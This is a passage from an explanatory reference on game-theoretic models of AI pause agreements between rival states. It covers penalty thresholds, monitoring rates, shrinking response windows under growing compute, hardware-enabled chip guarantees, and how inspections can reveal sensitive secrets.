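When governments respond to half of the detected violations and mistakes happen 5 percent of the time, deterring the more tempted cheater requires a penalty of 9.3, but honest states will not join if the penalty is above 5.7. If an automatic procedure raises the response probability to 90 percent, a penalty of 2.7 is enough to deter the cheater, and honest states will still join. But if the procedure also doubles the mistakes, no penalty can both deter the cheater and keep honest states willing to join. Automatic penalties are useful only if the parties can keep mistakes rare, and a fast procedure leaves less time to find them.

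On Route C, penalizing every alarm would punish most honest parties within a year. Basing the penalty on the on-site inspection that follows an alarm would punish fewer than 1 percent of them, but the penalty would come later.

Larger membership benefits make honest states more willing to join and give a cheater more to lose when the response comes. If w rises from 0.3 to 1, say because members get access to each other's chips and markets, penalties from 8.6 to 19 work against the cheater that gains 4 (second row of the table), where no penalty worked before. Negotiators who cannot agree on harsher penalties may therefore do better to offer more to members that comply.

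For some states w may be negative. Daley observes that a state that expects a large AI lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage has little reason to accept monitoring that would weaken it. If such a state refuses to join an agreement, no penalty can hold it to the terms. Koch and colleagues quote the strategist Colin Gray, who argued more broadly that the rivalries that make arms control necessary also make it unattainable.

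The parties could start with automatic steps that do little harm when they are wrong, such as an extra inspection or a temporary pause at one data center, and leave trade sanctions to a vote. A pause would also stop a run on declared chips before it finished, which a later fine could not do. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and penalties might likewise grow as the parties learn how often the procedure makes mistakes. Until they agreed on heavier penalties, the agreement would deter only parties with little to gain from cheating.

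## Testing an agreement to pause frontier AI for deterrence

Two countries that agree to pause AI development can punish a violation without a vote at the United Nations. If one secretly resumes work, the other can resume too, and both lose whatever the pause was worth to them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models whether that threat can hold two rivals to a pause, and for how long. The model is meant to test proposals such as Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

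### Four outcomes

One country leads in AI and the other follows. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Each then either keeps to the pause or secretly advances, so each country can end up with one of four payoffs:

- **C**, if both pause
- **T**, if it advances and its rival does not respond
- **R**, if both race
- **S**, if it waits while its rival advances

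Gan assumes that T > C > R > S for both countries, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a mutual pause.

These payoffs come from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

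| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances without a response (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The threat to restart has to be credible. A country that discovers a violation can restart and get R, or keep waiting and get S. It restarts if

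(1 − q₂)hZ > (c − d) + (q₂ − q₁)Y,

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of catastrophe when one and two countries advance, Z is the value of control, h is the country's share of it in a race, Y is the value of survival, and c and d are the costs of advancing and pausing. The left side is the strategic value that the country recovers by restarting. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to its survival. In the example, 1.2 is greater than 0.8, so restarting pays.

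Iklé's objection to merely restoring the balance does not apply here, because the cheater gives up a pause worth 2.5 and gets a race worth 1.0. The threat of a race deters cheating only if both governments think racing is much worse than pausing.

### The least monitoring that deters and the most that countries will pay for

Before the pause begins, the leader proposes a monitoring intensity m and the follower accepts or refuses. The intensity is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if a country were secretly advancing. A finding is useful only within the response window, w months long. Findings arrive at random and at a constant average rate, so the chance of at least one in time is

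1 − e^(−mw).

A country that cheats gets R if its rival discovers the violation in time and T if not. It prefers to comply if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R, or m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the countries need 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. The chance of a finding within the window is then 32 percent, which is again the threshold G/(G + L), since a country would gain 0.7 over compliance by cheating and would lose 1.5 if a finding came in time.

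A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but it seems low for a treaty about such a dangerous technology. If a government cheated anyway, because it misjudged the odds or valued control more than Gan assumes, its breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take ln(10)/12 = 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for 32 percent detection.

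The countries would not accept that much monitoring. Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only C − R = 1.5 more to each than a race, so each refuses any agreement that needs more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. Even at that limit, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51 percent of the time. The monitoring they would accept can therefore deter a breakout but not reliably prevent one. Even with enough monitoring, both countries will race if each expects the other to.

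### Why the window shrinks

The follower starts six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up after the leader halts. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading to it, which closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research. If the follower advances in secret, the leader has those 12 months to find out and restart.

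During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of that power, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret program that starts a year into the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but twice the research capacity, so it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. The leader has less time to respond, even though its visible advantage has not changed.

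| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperation after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, which is enough to deter cheating only while the window is at least 0.383/0.056 = 6.9 months long. The window falls below that length at month 18.9, and after that at least one country does better by refusing the agreement. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would pay them to, because cooperation is worth 0.70 and a race is worth 1.0.

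This problem is less severe for nuclear safeguards, because converting plutonium takes as long in the tenth year of a treaty as in the first. An AI inspectorate would have to tighten its detection goal throughout the pause. A goal of detecting violations within ten months would work at the start, but a follower that began cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader before inspectors detected it.

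### Near-equal rivals and cheaper monitoring

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on Gan's inputs. The table shows how it moves when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
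| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |
| Countries equal in every respect, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries equal in every respect, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts nearly to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan assumes. From month 31.8, the leader's scheduled restart would come before the follower could catch up, and the model no longer applies. Verified safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe during the pause, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. All these dates are well short of the five years in Plan A. The effect of faster computing growth suggests that a limit on new chips could prolong an agreement.

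A follower with as much computing power as the leader is the most worrying case. Although still six months behind, it relies on its own research instead of the leader's ideas, so its progress does not slow as it closes the gap. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's original cost, the agreement can't start. At half that cost, a window of 3.4 months is enough for it to start, but Gan's formula for the window implies that the agreement would last only about five months.

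If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret program puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the agreement can hold only if a small lead is of little use. Gan therefore asks how long a lead would have to be to give the cheater a decisive advantage. That length matters more than any other input in this case, and nobody knows whether it is six months or 18.

How long the agreement lasts also depends on how power would be divided in a race. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from breaking out. The agreement would then end at month 10.8.

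### Several layers and an uncertain response

The two calculations below are this reference's own extensions of the example and do not appear in Gan's paper.

Gan treats monitoring as a single stream of findings, but an inspectorate would have several layers. If two independent layers produce m₁ and m₂ findings a month, the chance that both miss a violation is

e^(−m₁w) × e^(−m₂w) = e^(−(m₁ + m₂)w).

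The finding rates of independent layers on the same route therefore add, which is the product rule in another form. For hidden data centers, Baker and colleagues list on-site inspections, satellite images, news and social media, and documents from suppliers, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. Suppose these produce 0.012, 0.007, 0.004 and 0.010 findings a month, respectively. On-site inspections, the best of the four, would alone find a violation within 12 months only 13 percent of the time. Together the four layers produce 0.033 findings a month, which is just enough to deter a violation at the start of the pause but too few by month 6.

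The sum is too high if the layers depend on each other. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open sources to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites, so an inspectorate could easily count the same finding twice.

The other extension concerns the response. Gan assumes that a country always restarts after a finding in time. Suppose instead that its government decides once, after the first finding, and restarts with probability s. Cheating is then unattractive if

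s × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 = 0.318.

If the government restarts after only half of findings, the probability of detection within the window has to rise from 32 to 64 percent. At the start of the pause, that takes 0.084 findings a month instead of 0.032. Both countries would accept at most 0.056, so no agreement is possible. At 0.056 findings a month, the detection probability is 49 percent, so the government must respond to at least 65 percent of findings. That share rises to 84 percent by month 12 and 98 percent by month 18 because the window is shrinking.

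The requirement is slightly less strict if every new finding gives the government another chance to act. If it responds to half of them, the countries need 0.064 findings a month, which is still too many. The lowest workable response probability is 57 percent.

In the earlier illustration, governments accepted the evidence and acted on it 56 percent of the time, just below both limits. A restart may be more likely than sanctions, though, because the injured country can restart without convincing other governments. But a government that had come to value the pause might prefer to believe an innocent explanation.

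### What Gan's example leaves out

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The risks of catastrophe are also inputs, and they are lower than in the simulation that supplies the response window, where two racing countries face an 80 percent risk. If governments believed this figure, a leading country that discovered a violation early in the pause would rather fall behind than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that governments stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

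Being overtaken may not be a disaster for the leader either. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months falls behind a cheating follower but still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to gain a military advantage.

The model assumes that every finding is true. With false alarms, one country might restart even though the other had complied. On Route C of the invented regime, where any alarm counts, an honest party had a 14 percent chance of a false alarm in 60 days. If its rival restarted at every alarm, the pause would have only a 25 percent chance of lasting 18 months. The countries would have to investigate alarms before restarting, and each month of investigation would shorten the response window by a month.

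The cheater in the model also cannot choose where to cheat. If it could, an average of 0.032 findings a month would not deter it when inspectors produced 0.06 at declared data centers and almost none at hidden ones, because it could cheat at the hidden ones. The model covers only a single round of decisions. Gan notes that the prospect of renewing an agreement many times could make countries more cooperative, while private findings or a race to install chips could make them less so.

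This is a single-author working paper, and its dates are best read as illustrations. The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of them, because it follows whenever capability stays fixed, computing power keeps growing and a cheater can use the extra power to speed up research.

### Stability with hardware guarantees

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a simpler model. They propose sealing a security processor together with each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. They then ask when two blocs would keep to an agreement based on such chips.

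They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe at 0. Let V be the value of winning, D the probability of catastrophe in a race, and W the probability that the first to defect wins. Neither side gains by defecting if

V × (1 − D) × W < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would keep that chance closer to 50 percent, because the other side could abandon the limits almost at once. They support the 10 percent figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the defector's chance must be below 56 percent for the agreement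 to be stable.

If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, the defector's chance of winning does not matter. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold for this risk as 1/V, but their own condition implies 1 − 1/V. When V is 1.5, the correction lowers the threshold from 67 percent to 33 percent, which makes their case stronger.

Monitoring can look less important in Aarne and Petrie's model than in Gan's. In Gan's example, surviving with full control is worth 5 and surviving with half of it is worth 3, so V is 5/3, or about 1.67, and a race carries a 40 percent risk. With these numbers, and leaving out development costs, Aarne and Petrie's condition holds unless winning is certain. Gan's countries need monitoring because a breakout that meets no response always succeeds and carries a risk of only 20 percent. Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat by a rival as equally bad as a catastrophe. They admit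 that real states would probably prefer defeat, and that preference makes defecting more tempting.

Their condition does not include time, but Gan's argument suggests that it matters. As computing power grows during a pause, a defector can build a longer lead before anyone responds, so its chance of winning rises. An agreement that passes the test in its first year might therefore fail it in its third.

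Aarne and Petrie's most useful comparison is between chips that only report violations and chips that block them. They expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases. If one state secretly learns to disable the blocking, its rivals' chips remain restricted while it moves ahead. With reporting alone, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the violation. The advantage of blocking is that no state can suddenly abandon rules built into its hardware, whereas if an agreement based on reporting collapses, all the computing power on both sides is available for an immediate race.

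### When monitoring itself is a threat

Gan's upper limit on monitoring comes from the cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, doubt that cost often prevents monitoring, because inspectors usually cost far less than weapons and wars. They think states refuse monitoring mainly because it reveals too much. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

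In the model, a state that might arm can open itself to monitoring by a rival. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter the state from arming in secret, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible when deterrence requires the state to reveal more than is safe. If monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

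Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. Inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons without entering his palaces and questioning his guards, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq could have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war, though nobody can test that claim.

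States have sometimes avoided the problem. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. They did not limit aircraft or armies, because checking those limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how few military supplies it had. In the 1980s, the United States dropped its demand to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections, with a sensor at one production plant that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

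AI data centers could raise the same fears. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), inspectors who count chips might learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the site's security systems, and a rival that helped develop the monitoring equipment could hide a backdoor in it. Gan leaves these dangers out of the monitoring cost. If they limited the countries to 0.04 findings a month, the window would have to last at least 9.6 months, and the agreement would fail before the end of the first year even if monitoring were free.

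Coe and Vaynman's theory also raises the same difficulty as Gan's clock. The faster a state could arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. Growing computing power would therefore raise the level of monitoring needed for deterrence, while the safe level might stay the same.

Governments can reduce the conflict by keeping other secrets away from the places inspectors visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites. Aarne and Petrie suggest that their chips could also help, because the owner would know exactly which claim it was proving and could refuse to prove others. To guard against backdoors, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would work only if both processors agreed. These measures help most with declared data centers. A search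 for hidden ones may still lead inspectors to a military base, where the host has the most to lose from letting them in.
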